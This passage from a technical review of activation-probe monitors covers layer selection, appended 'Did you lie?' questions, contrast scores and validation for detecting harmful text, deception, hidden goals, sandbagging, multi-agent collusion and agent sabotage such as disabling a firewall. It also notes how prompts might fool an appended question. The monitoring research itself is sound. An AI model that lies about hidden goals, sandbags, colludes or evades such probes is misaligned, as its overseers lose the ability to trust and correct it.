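More data helped all the designs, but usually only slightly once the training set was large. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of three large models and four designs, but by at most 0.010 in ten of them. The two exceptions were on Kimi K3, where the axial probe gained 0.026 and the MLP ensemble gained 0.175. The linear ensemble gained only 0.007 on that model, far less than its 0.09 gap to the multi-token designs. At a fixed 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed average AUROC by at most 0.005, so the number of examples mattered more than the number of families.

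### Learning how much each layer counts

In FIBS the researchers fixed the six layers in advance. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, instead let the probe weight all the layers. Their probe first summarises the tokens within each layer as one vector, then combines those vectors into one. They compared three ways of doing both steps on Llama-3.2-3B. The model's 28 layers, plus the tokens' starting vectors, give 29 summaries to combine.

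The simplest version takes the mean or maximum at both stages. The second version, a scoring gate, computes a weight for each layer summary $v_l$:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{e^{q_l}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}, \qquad q_l = \tanh(w \cdot v_l)$$

The third uses self-attention, so the summaries can exchange information before the probe combines them. The table shows F1 scores for detecting toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts:

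| Method | Trained numbers | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on a different safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The ranking was the same on two other language models. The self-attention version also did slightly better than a separate 780-million-parameter classifier trained for the task, which scored 82.2. The self-attention version increased the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 88 when the separate classifier ran first. These scores don't show how much the extra layers contributed, because Meyoyan and Del Corro changed the token and layer stages together and didn't test the same designs on a single layer.

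The gate's weights suggest where the useful evidence was. For correctly classified toxic prompts, the gate distributed its weight over layers 17 to 28. For harmless ones, it put most weight on the last two layers and some on the starting vectors. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that safety information is spread across the model's layers.

However, the gate's design means it must spread its weight across layers, even if one layer contains all the evidence. The tanh function keeps every $q_l$ between −1 and 1, so no layer can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. If one of the 29 summaries had the highest possible score and all the others had the lowest, it would still get only 21% of the total weight.

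In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues used a probe that attends only over layers. It reads every layer at the last token of a reply, compresses each layer's activations to 128 numbers, and passes them through a small transformer. They tested it on two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions, using five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

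When trained and tested on ordinary replies, the cross-layer probe had an AUROC 0.001 to 0.016 higher than the better of two last-layer probes. On two of the five models, a method that didn't use the cross-layer probe did better still. For Gemma-2B, that method was a linear probe on a single attention head, with an AUROC of 0.735 compared with 0.727 for the cross-layer probe. Suresh and colleagues report larger gains on questions from new domains. But the last layer is a weak baseline for models of this size, since a middle layer often beats it by several hundredths of AUROC. Some of the small gain on ordinary replies may therefore come simply from access to middle layers.

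Jiao and Anderson's work on unsafe agent trajectories suggests that the last layers add little once a probe combines the earlier ones. Their multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B had a macro-F1 of 86.2, and it still scored 85.3 when it used only the layers up to layer 22 of 36. Their probe on layer 22 alone scored 80.9 on validation data. Most of the improvement over a single layer therefore seems to come from combining layers up to that depth.

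### Noise, different evidence or no need to guess

Averaging can help even if every layer contains the same evidence. Suppose $K$ layers each give a score in which harmful texts are higher by $\delta$, with random variation of size $\sigma$. If the variation in any two layers has a correlation of $\rho$, the distance between harmful and harmless texts after averaging, in units of the remaining variation, is

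$$d_K = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

If probes on single layers each have an AUROC of 0.92, averaging the scores of six gives an AUROC above 0.999 if their errors are independent, 0.97 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.94 if the correlation is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, adding more layers cannot raise the AUROC above 0.942. High correlations are likely because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a few well-spaced layers should provide most of the benefit.

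Cunningham and colleagues saw the same principle when they combined a probe with a separate language-model classifier. Their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together.

Including a poor layer can make an average less accurate. If one of the six layers has no signal but just as much variation, and the correlation is 0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.90, below that of a single good layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by dropping any layer whose training loss was 0.6 or more. Always guessing 50% would give a loss of 0.69 on their balanced data, so the rule removes only layers that have learned very little. All six layers passed for every final ensemble.

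Reading several layers also removes the risk of choosing a bad one, which matters more when the layers differ more. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a case where this would bring almost no benefit. They trained linear probes on committees of four AI agents, two of which had secretly agreed how to vote, and then tested the probes on blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to another through innocent-sounding remarks.

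The best of the five ways of combining the agents' activations had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on all four models. Each figure is the average of the AUROCs at different layers, not the AUROC of a score averaged across layers. An average so close to 1 means that nearly every layer in the range worked, so choosing a better layer or combining layers could not have improved the results much.

The same probes had much more room for improvement on other tests. When the colluding agents sabotaged code reviews or manipulated stock prices, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. In a third-party environment where nobody had told the agents to collude, the five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. Probes trained on agents that follow instructions to collude may be detecting something that is absent when collusion arises by itself, in which case adding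 layers wouldn't help.

Showing that layers contain different evidence is harder. Claude Sonnet 4's probe kept improving as it read more layers. Noise reduction alone would probably not produce that much improvement if neighbouring layers are highly correlated, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't report those correlations. A fairer test would compare the joined probe with an average of separately trained probes on the same layers. A large advantage for the joined probe would suggest that the layers correct one another, as in the chemistry example.

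### Directions that turn between layers

Some methods also depend on whether a property has the same direction at every layer. Suppose harm moves the activation by (1, 0) at one layer and by (−1, 0) at another. A separate probe on each layer would detect it, but if a builder averages the two vectors and then applies one set of weights, the shifts cancel. This may be one reason why taking the mean or maximum did worst in Meyoyan and Del Corro's comparison. Averaging the separate probes' scores avoids the problem because each layer has its own weights.

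Suresh and colleagues point out that residual connections put all layers in roughly the same space. The direction that separates harmful from harmless texts can still change between layers, because each layer can add to the difference between them. For example, if the difference is (3, 0) at layer 12 and later layers add (0, 4), it becomes (3, 4) at layer 20, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The original signal is still present at layer 20, but a probe with layer 12's weights would miss what the later layers added.

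Vennemeyer and colleagues' results on sycophancy show that directions can turn a long way. The cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from about 0.99 to 0.07, which means the angle between them grew from about 8° to 86°, so at least one of them must have turned by about 39° or more.

The direction for deception may also change from layer to layer, but the sycophancy result doesn't establish this. A builder can check by computing the cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions at two layers, or by testing one layer's probe on another layer's activations. With few examples, chance differences between the probes will also lower the similarity, so it helps to compare the result with the similarity between two probes trained on different halves of the data at the same layer.

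The axial probe can follow directions that turn from layer to layer without separate weights for each layer. It compresses every layer's activations to 256 numbers in the same way, which leaves room for several directions, and adds a learned label that identifies the layer. The covariance-based probe has separate weights for each layer. Both reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Kimi K3, so sharing the compression doesn't seem to have hurt the axial probe's performance much on that model.

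### Small training sets

A probe that concatenates the activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 times as many weights as a single-layer probe, so it can fit accidental features of a small training set even more easily. Averaging the outputs of 32 single-layer probes uses as many weights in total, but each probe is trained separately, so an accidental feature that only one of them fits has little effect on the average.

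Results on familiar data can hide this problem. On held-out FIBS transcripts for Nemotron-3 Ultra, the axial probe had a validation AUROC of 0.999, while the linear probes on single layers averaged 0.969. But on SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble caught 46% of positive steps and the axial probe caught 30%. The more flexible axial probe had probably learned features of FIBS that don't carry over to agents. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on only 3,000 transcripts, the results also varied widely between random selections, especially for the axial probe.

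Probes with more weights don't always do worse on new data. Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe had 35 million weights, yet its F1 on ToxicChat dropped the least when they trained it on a different safety dataset instead of ToxicChat. It dropped by 11.6 points, compared with 20.2 points for probes that used the mean or maximum.

One remedy is to compress the joined vector before training the classifier. Rose and colleagues did this for a similar problem, in which they joined activations from four agents rather than several layers. For Llama-3.1-70B, that gives 32,768 numbers per run, and their main training environment had only 100 runs. They reduced each joined vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and then fitted a logistic regression. This was the best of their five methods on uninstructed collusion,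 with an AUROC of 0.73. But the compression doesn't use the labels, so it can discard a direction that separates the classes well but accounts for little of the variation.

It is unclear how many examples the more flexible designs need. The smallest dataset Meyoyan and Del Corro used had 7,000 examples, whereas Bajwa and Poesio built their deception probes from 306 facts.

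## Asking the model a question and reading its answer

Most of the probes described so far look for evidence that happens to be readable in a text's own activations. A builder can instead add a few tokens after the text, such as the question "Does the passage contain violence?", and have the probe read the activations of those tokens. The model's next word should then be "Yes" or "No", so the last token's activation has to contain whatever the model has gathered that bears on the answer. The last token is the same for every text, which removes the punctuation problem, and the model's own attention pools the information from across the text.

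### Asking about a passage

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI tested this method on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They asked the model about harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and errors in its own answers to hard factual questions, then trained a logistic regression on the last token's activations. Adding the question improved on an ordinary probe, especially when there were few training examples or when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example in language. With no labelled examples, using the model's own answer worked reasonably well, but with enough labels the probes clearly did better.

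The question can come before the passage as well as after it. Under causal attention, the question can affect how the model processes the passage only if it comes first. But the passage's activations then differ for every question, so the model has to process the passage again each time. Checking a 2,000-token conversation for ten categories, with a 30-token question for each, then takes over 20,000 tokens. With the questions only at the end, the model processes the conversation once and then the ten questions, which takes 2,300 tokens.

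In Anthropic's 2025 work on jailbreak detectors that need little computation, Cunningham and colleagues tested a suffix probe. They appended a request to determine whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then read the activations at the final token. The probe was about as accurate as their moving-average probe, which reads the prompt's own tokens. It needs more computation because the model has to process the suffix. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, but its illustrative figures are 3% of the model's computation for the suffix probe and 0.1% for the moving-average probe. The suffix also delays the reply slightly if the check has to finish first.

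That difference matters when the probe is the first stage of a larger system. If it passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the model, the two stages together use 8% of the model's compute with the suffix probe and 5.1% with the moving-average probe. Nobody attacked either probe directly in these tests. An appended question might give attackers a new way to fool the probe, because they could write instructions into the prompt about how to answer the question.

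### Filling in the answer and subtracting

Hollinsworth and colleagues also fill in the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Append a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript.
2. Fill in "Yes." as the assistant's reply, run the model over the new tokens and record the probe's score.
3. Do the same with "No." as the reply.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

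The result is called a contrast score. To see what the subtraction achieves, suppose that the probe's score for transcript $x$ with answer $a$ has three parts:

$$s(x, a) = c(x) + r(a) + t(x, a)$$

Here $c$ depends only on the transcript, for instance its topic, $r$ depends only on the answer word, and $t$ is high when the answer is false. The contrast score is then

$$s(x, \text{Yes}) - s(x, \text{No}) = \big[r(\text{Yes}) - r(\text{No})\big] + \big[t(x, \text{Yes}) - t(x, \text{No})\big]$$

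The context term has gone, and the word term is the same for every transcript, so it only shifts the threshold. In the table, a conversation about fraud raises every score by 4:

| Transcript | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply about cooking | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Lie about cooking | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Honest reply about fraud | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Lie about fraud | 5 | 3 | 2 |

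The "Yes" score alone is higher for the honest reply about fraud than for the lie about cooking, but the contrast separates lies from honest replies perfectly. If the question is "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lie is "No", so the order of subtraction is reversed.

In practice, the cancellation is less exact. The two ensembles in *Telling FIBS* convert each score to a probability before subtracting. With the numbers in the table, the contrast would be 0.46 for the lie about cooking but only 0.04 for the lie about fraud. The sign is still right, but a threshold of 0.1 would miss the lie about fraud.

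The probe has to learn from its training data to compare the answer with what came before. In the FIBS transcripts with follow-up questions, the first reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, in all four combinations, and the label depends on the final answer. A "Yes" and a deceptive first reply therefore each appear in both classes, so neither is enough by itself to predict the label.

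Adding a follow-up doesn't always help. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) appends an exchange in which the assistant affirms that it responded truthfully. This had little effect when the detector's training data and the task came from the same source. Across other datasets, Llama's AUROC stayed the same on one, rose slightly on a second and rose a lot on a third, but Qwen's fell on all of them.

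### Starting a new turn in the middle of a reply

Instead of a question, the added tokens can be just the assistant header, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Chat models learn in training to refuse at the start of their turn, right after this header. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) inserts the header partway through a reply, as if the assistant were starting again, and applies a linear probe to the activations at one of its tokens. The insertion is then discarded, and the reply continues as before unless the probe flags it.

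They trained the probes on about 600,000 examples, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. In every model family they tested, a probe on the inserted header had higher training accuracy at every layer than a probe on the last generated token. The header probe's validation accuracy exceeded 99.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 15 of 32 and the header's role word, "assistant". An inserted line break is also the same token every time but worked much less well, so the header's advantage must come partly from what the model has learned to do there.

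In the main test, Zhang and colleagues started the model's reply with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text and checked whether each defence stopped it. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 such tokens, as ranges over four sets of harmful requests. The last column covers harmless prompts with alarming words. "New turn" means letting the model write up to 20 tokens after the header to see whether it refuses.

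| Defence | Harmful replies stopped | Harmless prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| New turn | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

The probe may have achieved part of its near-perfect score by detecting the text's source rather than its harmfulness. A GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote both the harmful text in this test and the harmful training examples, while the harmless training examples came from public datasets.

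A second test avoids this problem because the monitored model wrote the replies itself. Zhang and colleagues ran four kinds of jailbreak against Gemma-2-9B and checked the reply every 25 tokens. The attack success rate fell from over 50% to 2%. The probe also kept working after fine-tuning that weakened the model's refusals. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, it still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens, and after fine-tuning on harmful data it stopped about 90%.

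Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the reply is, because the model reuses its intermediate results for earlier tokens and processes only the header. A guard model of similar size needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token reply. Zhang and colleagues equate one check with generating one extra token, so checking every 25 tokens would add about 4% to the computation needed to write the reply. A guard model that also reused its intermediate results between checks would probably narrow the time gap.

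### "Did you lie?"

Detecting lies is harder than detecting harmful text because the evidence may not be in the text. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained a probe specifically for follow-up questions. They asked a model which country a famous city is in, and used the system prompt to tell it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No".

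The probe worked fairly well on prompted lying. Cooney and colleagues tested it and three other detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using about 5,000 trivia answers. Half of the prompts that induced lying also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

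The harder test used 13 model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues built them from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind silently assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, but when asked about the user's gender, it denies knowing it. Its reasoning reveals the assumption in remarks such as "I do know the user is female". Other organisms invent citations on AI-safety questions or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English.

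A false denial is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. A model could instead have learned to give the denial with no internal sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only the lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. The model organisms with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

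The table compares each detector's median result on these organisms with its result on prompted lying in the same base models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
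| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The follow-up probe kept the highest balanced accuracy, but its AUROC on the organisms was the same as the reply probe's, so asking the question didn't improve the ranking of lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was higher because its threshold carried over better to the new models. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

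Fine-tuning seems to have caused much of the follow-up probe's decline. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about gender in the ordinary model's system prompt instead of training them in, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90.

### Hidden goals in the FIBS study

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism and an eighth of their own. The eighth recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. Each organism lied when it denied its own hidden goal and answered honestly when it denied the others' goals. The researchers removed the organism's reasoning, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated their axial probe's contrast score.

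They compared the probe with a simple alternative, the model's own probabilities for the two answers:

$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

This measure, the self-report, can reveal a lie even when the model would repeat it. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9% after an honest denial and 98% after a false one. It would answer "Yes" both times, but the self-report rises from −6.9 to −3.9.

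| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught at 2% false positives, probe | Same, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protects animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
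| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Its median over all eight was 0.908, while the self-report's was 0.913. The two methods do well on different organisms, which suggests that combining them could help. The self-report needs no training data, so a builder who plans to append a question anyway should measure its performance first.

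The mathematics organism's label may be wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't fully believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation involves mathematics. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it was "trained to underperform", not that it does so. When they put a mathematics question and the organism's deliberately bad answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that the bad answer is now in the transcript, so the probe can compare the denial with visible evidence, as it learned to do from its training data.

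### Why the two studies differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to the earlier study, on the seven shared types of organism. They kept the reasoning and appended no follow-up question, so their better result did not come from asking one.

| | *Did you lie?* | *Telling FIBS* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about cities | 163,016 transcripts, mostly by other models |
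| What the probe reads | One layer at the "Yes" or "No" | Six layers, final two turns |
| Added question | "Did you lie in the last message?" | None |
| Base models | Two Qwen versions | The newer of the two |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The probe's design explains nearly half of the 0.19 gap, and possibly all of it. Linear probes trained on FIBS that read one token at one of the four deeper layers had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe scored about 0.09 higher than the best of these. The rest of the gap, up to 0.11, could come from differences in the training data, base models or test questions, which the comparison doesn't separate.

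The reasoning may have helped too. Both studies kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the hidden goal, and attention can carry that information into the denial. The main FIBS test removed the reasoning and added the question, and its average AUROC on the two gender organisms was 0.82, compared with 0.95 here. On the four organisms that concern animals, flattery, citations and self-promotion, the average barely differed between the two tests.

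### How much the wording matters

On small models, whether a probe works can depend on how the question is worded. Hollinsworth and colleagues used three follow-up questions to monitor agents in the SHADE-Arena sabotage tests. The first was about actions "misaligned to the user's intent", the second about anything the user had not asked for, and the third about "a hidden side task". On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the same probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.33 between questions. On Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, it varied by at most 0.06.

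The question about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe. It is also the most specific question and describes exactly what the test contains. Someone building a probe without knowing what form the misbehaviour will take can't write such a question, so the broader ones give a fairer idea of how the probe will perform in use.

Wording mattered more on BashArena, where honest work often resembles sabotage. Many of its ordinary tasks require the agent to edit a firewall's settings, and one side task is to disable the firewall. The specific question raised AUROC on BashArena by 0.03 to 0.07 on two of the three large models, and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3. For trivia lies, Cooney and colleagues found only a small effect. Their probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 with "did you lie", and 0.79 when the question asked whether the answer was honest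 or truthful.

### A belief or a prepared answer

A probe that reads "Yes" or "No" might detect what the model believes about its earlier reply, or only the answer it is about to give. Cooney and colleagues discarded false confessions from their training data, so a "Yes" to "Did you lie?" came only from models that had lied. A probe could classify those examples by the word alone and learn nothing useful about models that always deny lying. The word can't be the only cue their probe uses, because it still worked on the prompted versions of the gender organisms, which also deny their secret.

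Filling in both answers prevents the probe from relying on the answer word itself, but the activation could still reflect whether the model was likely to write that word. The probe would then indirectly measure the model's self-report. The probe and the self-report have nearly equal medians on hidden goals, which is consistent with this explanation.

Other results suggest that probes can detect more than the prepared answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions. With a follow-up question and contrast scores, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the models with 9 billion parameters or more, while self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 models. However, the honest answers came from 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so the probes may partly have distinguished the questions rather than the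 honesty of the answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a DeepSeek model. The model often failed to refuse after an inserted header, but a probe on the same header still stopped nearly all the harmful replies.

The Bird Labs organism provides the most direct test. When it talks to enterprise customers, its denials of the hidden goal are lies, and the probe caught 94% of them at a 2% false positive rate. With free users, the model has no such goal, so the same denials are true, and the probe flagged only 2% of them, though the weights were the same and the system prompts differed by one line. The probe therefore responds to whether the goal is active, which is close to what "belief" should mean here. But the researchers trained this organism to imitate a model that had the goal in its prompt, and a goal that arose in some other way might leave a different trace.

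The layer can also determine whether a probe detects the true answer or its reverse. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes were trained on truthful contexts and then applied to models instructed to lie. They gave the true answer at middle layers and the reverse at later ones. A second experiment used inserted replies that stated no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the instructions the model had received, so a high AUROC can reflect an instruction to lie rather than a lie.

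The same paper recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer. For example, a builder could tell the model to write "A" for yes in half of the transcripts and "B" for yes in the rest. A probe that had learned only to recognise the symbol would then perform at chance. A probe that recognises the meaning of the model's prepared answer would still pass, so this check rules out only the simplest explanation other than the probe detecting belief.

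## Choosing the layer and tokens, and testing the choice on new data

The best layer and pooling rule vary from task to task, so a builder with a new task has to find them by experiment. But the highest score among many candidates is partly luck, and a choice that works on the training data may not work on the texts the monitor will classify.

### A selection procedure

The evidence so far suggests a procedure with five steps:

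1. Work out where in the text the behaviour occurs, and fix the detection mask there before looking at any scores.
2. Pick two or three pooling rules that suit the evidence, such as the last token, the mean and an attention probe.
3. Sweep the layers for each rule by cross-validation, using only the training data.
4. Choose a layer inside a broad plateau, even if another layer scores slightly higher.
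5. Freeze the mask, pooling rule, layer, weights and threshold, then test the probe once on data of another kind.

The token mask is chosen first because scores are a bad guide to it. The mask with the highest score could include tokens that reveal the answer, such as the system prompt in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data.

Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer by sweeping with one kind of probe, a difference of means on averaged activations, and then used that layer for all five probes. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the difference-of-means probes. A separate sweep for each pooling rule is fairer, but it adds candidates, which makes it more likely that one scores best by luck.

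A plateau is safer than a peak because the curve can shift when the data change. Long and colleagues' best layer in Llama-3.1-8B moved from 14 to 16 when the statements became more complex. A shift like that could leave a layer at the edge of a plateau outside the plateau, but not a layer in the middle. By this reasoning, layer 15 or 16 would be a safer choice than layer 12 for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, whose plateau runs from layer 11 to layer 20. However, nobody has shown that the middle of a plateau transfers better. The exact choice usually makes little difference. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), replacing the best layer with the second or third best changed no model's result by more than 0.015, on a scale based on correlation.

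When a probe scores close to 1 at every layer, the data may be too easy to show which layer is best. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer for a deception probe, and warns that the probe may have learned the examples' template rather than deception. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) also found little difference between layers on easy data in GPT-2 and BERT. On harder data the layers differed, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, probably because single words revealed the bias.

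Easy training data can also lead a sweep to a poor layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* picks the earliest layer with the highest validation score. For two of its probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, this rule chose layers 4 and 5, presumably because the scores were already close to their maximum there. One of these probes had an AUROC of 0.645 on role-play data at layer 4, compared with 0.862 at layer 22.

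A builder who has several labelled datasets can reduce this risk by choosing the layer that does best across all of them. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) trains a difference-of-means probe on 70% of each of $S$ datasets, scores it on the other 30%, and selects

$$l^* = \arg\max_l \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}_s(l)$$

The final test uses a dataset that played no part in choosing the layer and tokens. A layer that works only because of one dataset's format is less likely to be chosen, because its lower scores on the other datasets reduce its average.

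The last step allows only one test because a builder who sees the result and then changes the layer has used the test data to choose it. Readers need to know about any further tests. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, fixed the middle layer of each model in advance and labelled the results for two other layers as chosen after the fact.

### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

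Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and that a builder tests them on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_- - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_+\, n_-}}$$

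The standard error here is 0.031, so a layer's measured score will typically be about 0.03 too high or too low. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The layer with the highest measured score would therefore appear to score about 0.865, which is 0.065 above its true score.

In practice the layers' errors are not independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and the builder tests all of them on the same examples, so an unusually easy set of examples raises every score. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the overestimate becomes

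$$2.07 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The overestimate is 0.046 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and 0.029 if they have a correlation of 0.8. Four times as many examples would halve each figure. Three pooling rules at 32 layers make 96 candidates, and with independent errors the overestimate would rise from 0.065 to about 0.08. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) analyzes the general problem mathematically.

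Errors of this size matter because the differences between layers are often no larger. In the sweeps described earlier, the best layer scored between 0 and about 0.08 higher than the last. The comparison also favors earlier layers, because there are 31 of them and only one last layer. If all 32 were equally good and their errors were independent, an earlier layer would score highest 31 times in 32, and the builder would see an advantage that doesn't exist.

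In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data instead of separate validation data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the output when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In 11 comparisons, the intermediate layer kept its advantage when chosen on validation data.

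The effect can be smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares 12 layers per model on several tasks and finds that the best layer's accuracy is 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a properly selected layer's. Chance inflates the best score less with 12 candidate layers than with 32, which is a reason to test only every second or third layer when examples are scarce.

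A confidence interval around the winning layer's score doesn't correct the error, because the usual interval assumes that the builder chose the layer in advance. *PRISM* (2026), which selects layers for probes of unsafe tool calls, makes this point about its own intervals.

### Nested validation

Nested validation gives a fair estimate without a separate test set. It puts the whole layer sweep inside another round of cross-validation:

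1. Split the examples into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run a complete layer sweep on the other four parts, with its own cross-validation, and choose a layer.
3. Train a probe at that layer on the four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one set aside, and average the five scores.

The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average estimates how well the selection procedure works. To get the final probe, the builder runs the sweep once more on all the examples. With five inner folds and 32 layers, the inner sweeps require 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 probes, which is practical because they all use the same stored activations.

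The five choices also show how stable the best layer is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested validation with 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected most often, but in only 16 splits, and layer 29 was selected in 13. Scores at neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable. When scores plateau like this, the selected layer varies between splits, and any layer on the plateau would do.

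It would be more worrying if the best layers were far apart. The forum post *sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations* reports that the best layer for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, was 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 4 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and 12 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The models may differ, but the training data were only 32 pairs of prompts, so one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The sandbagging prompts also mention "not appearing too capable", so a probe at layer 4 could be detecting those words.

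Nested validation corrects only the error from choosing the layer and tokens. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, wrong labels or related examples on both sides of a split. If every training example has the same flaw, each of the five parts has it too. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes lost at least 0.20 AUROC on real conversations, a loss that nested validation on the training data could not have predicted.

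### How much the location matters beside other choices

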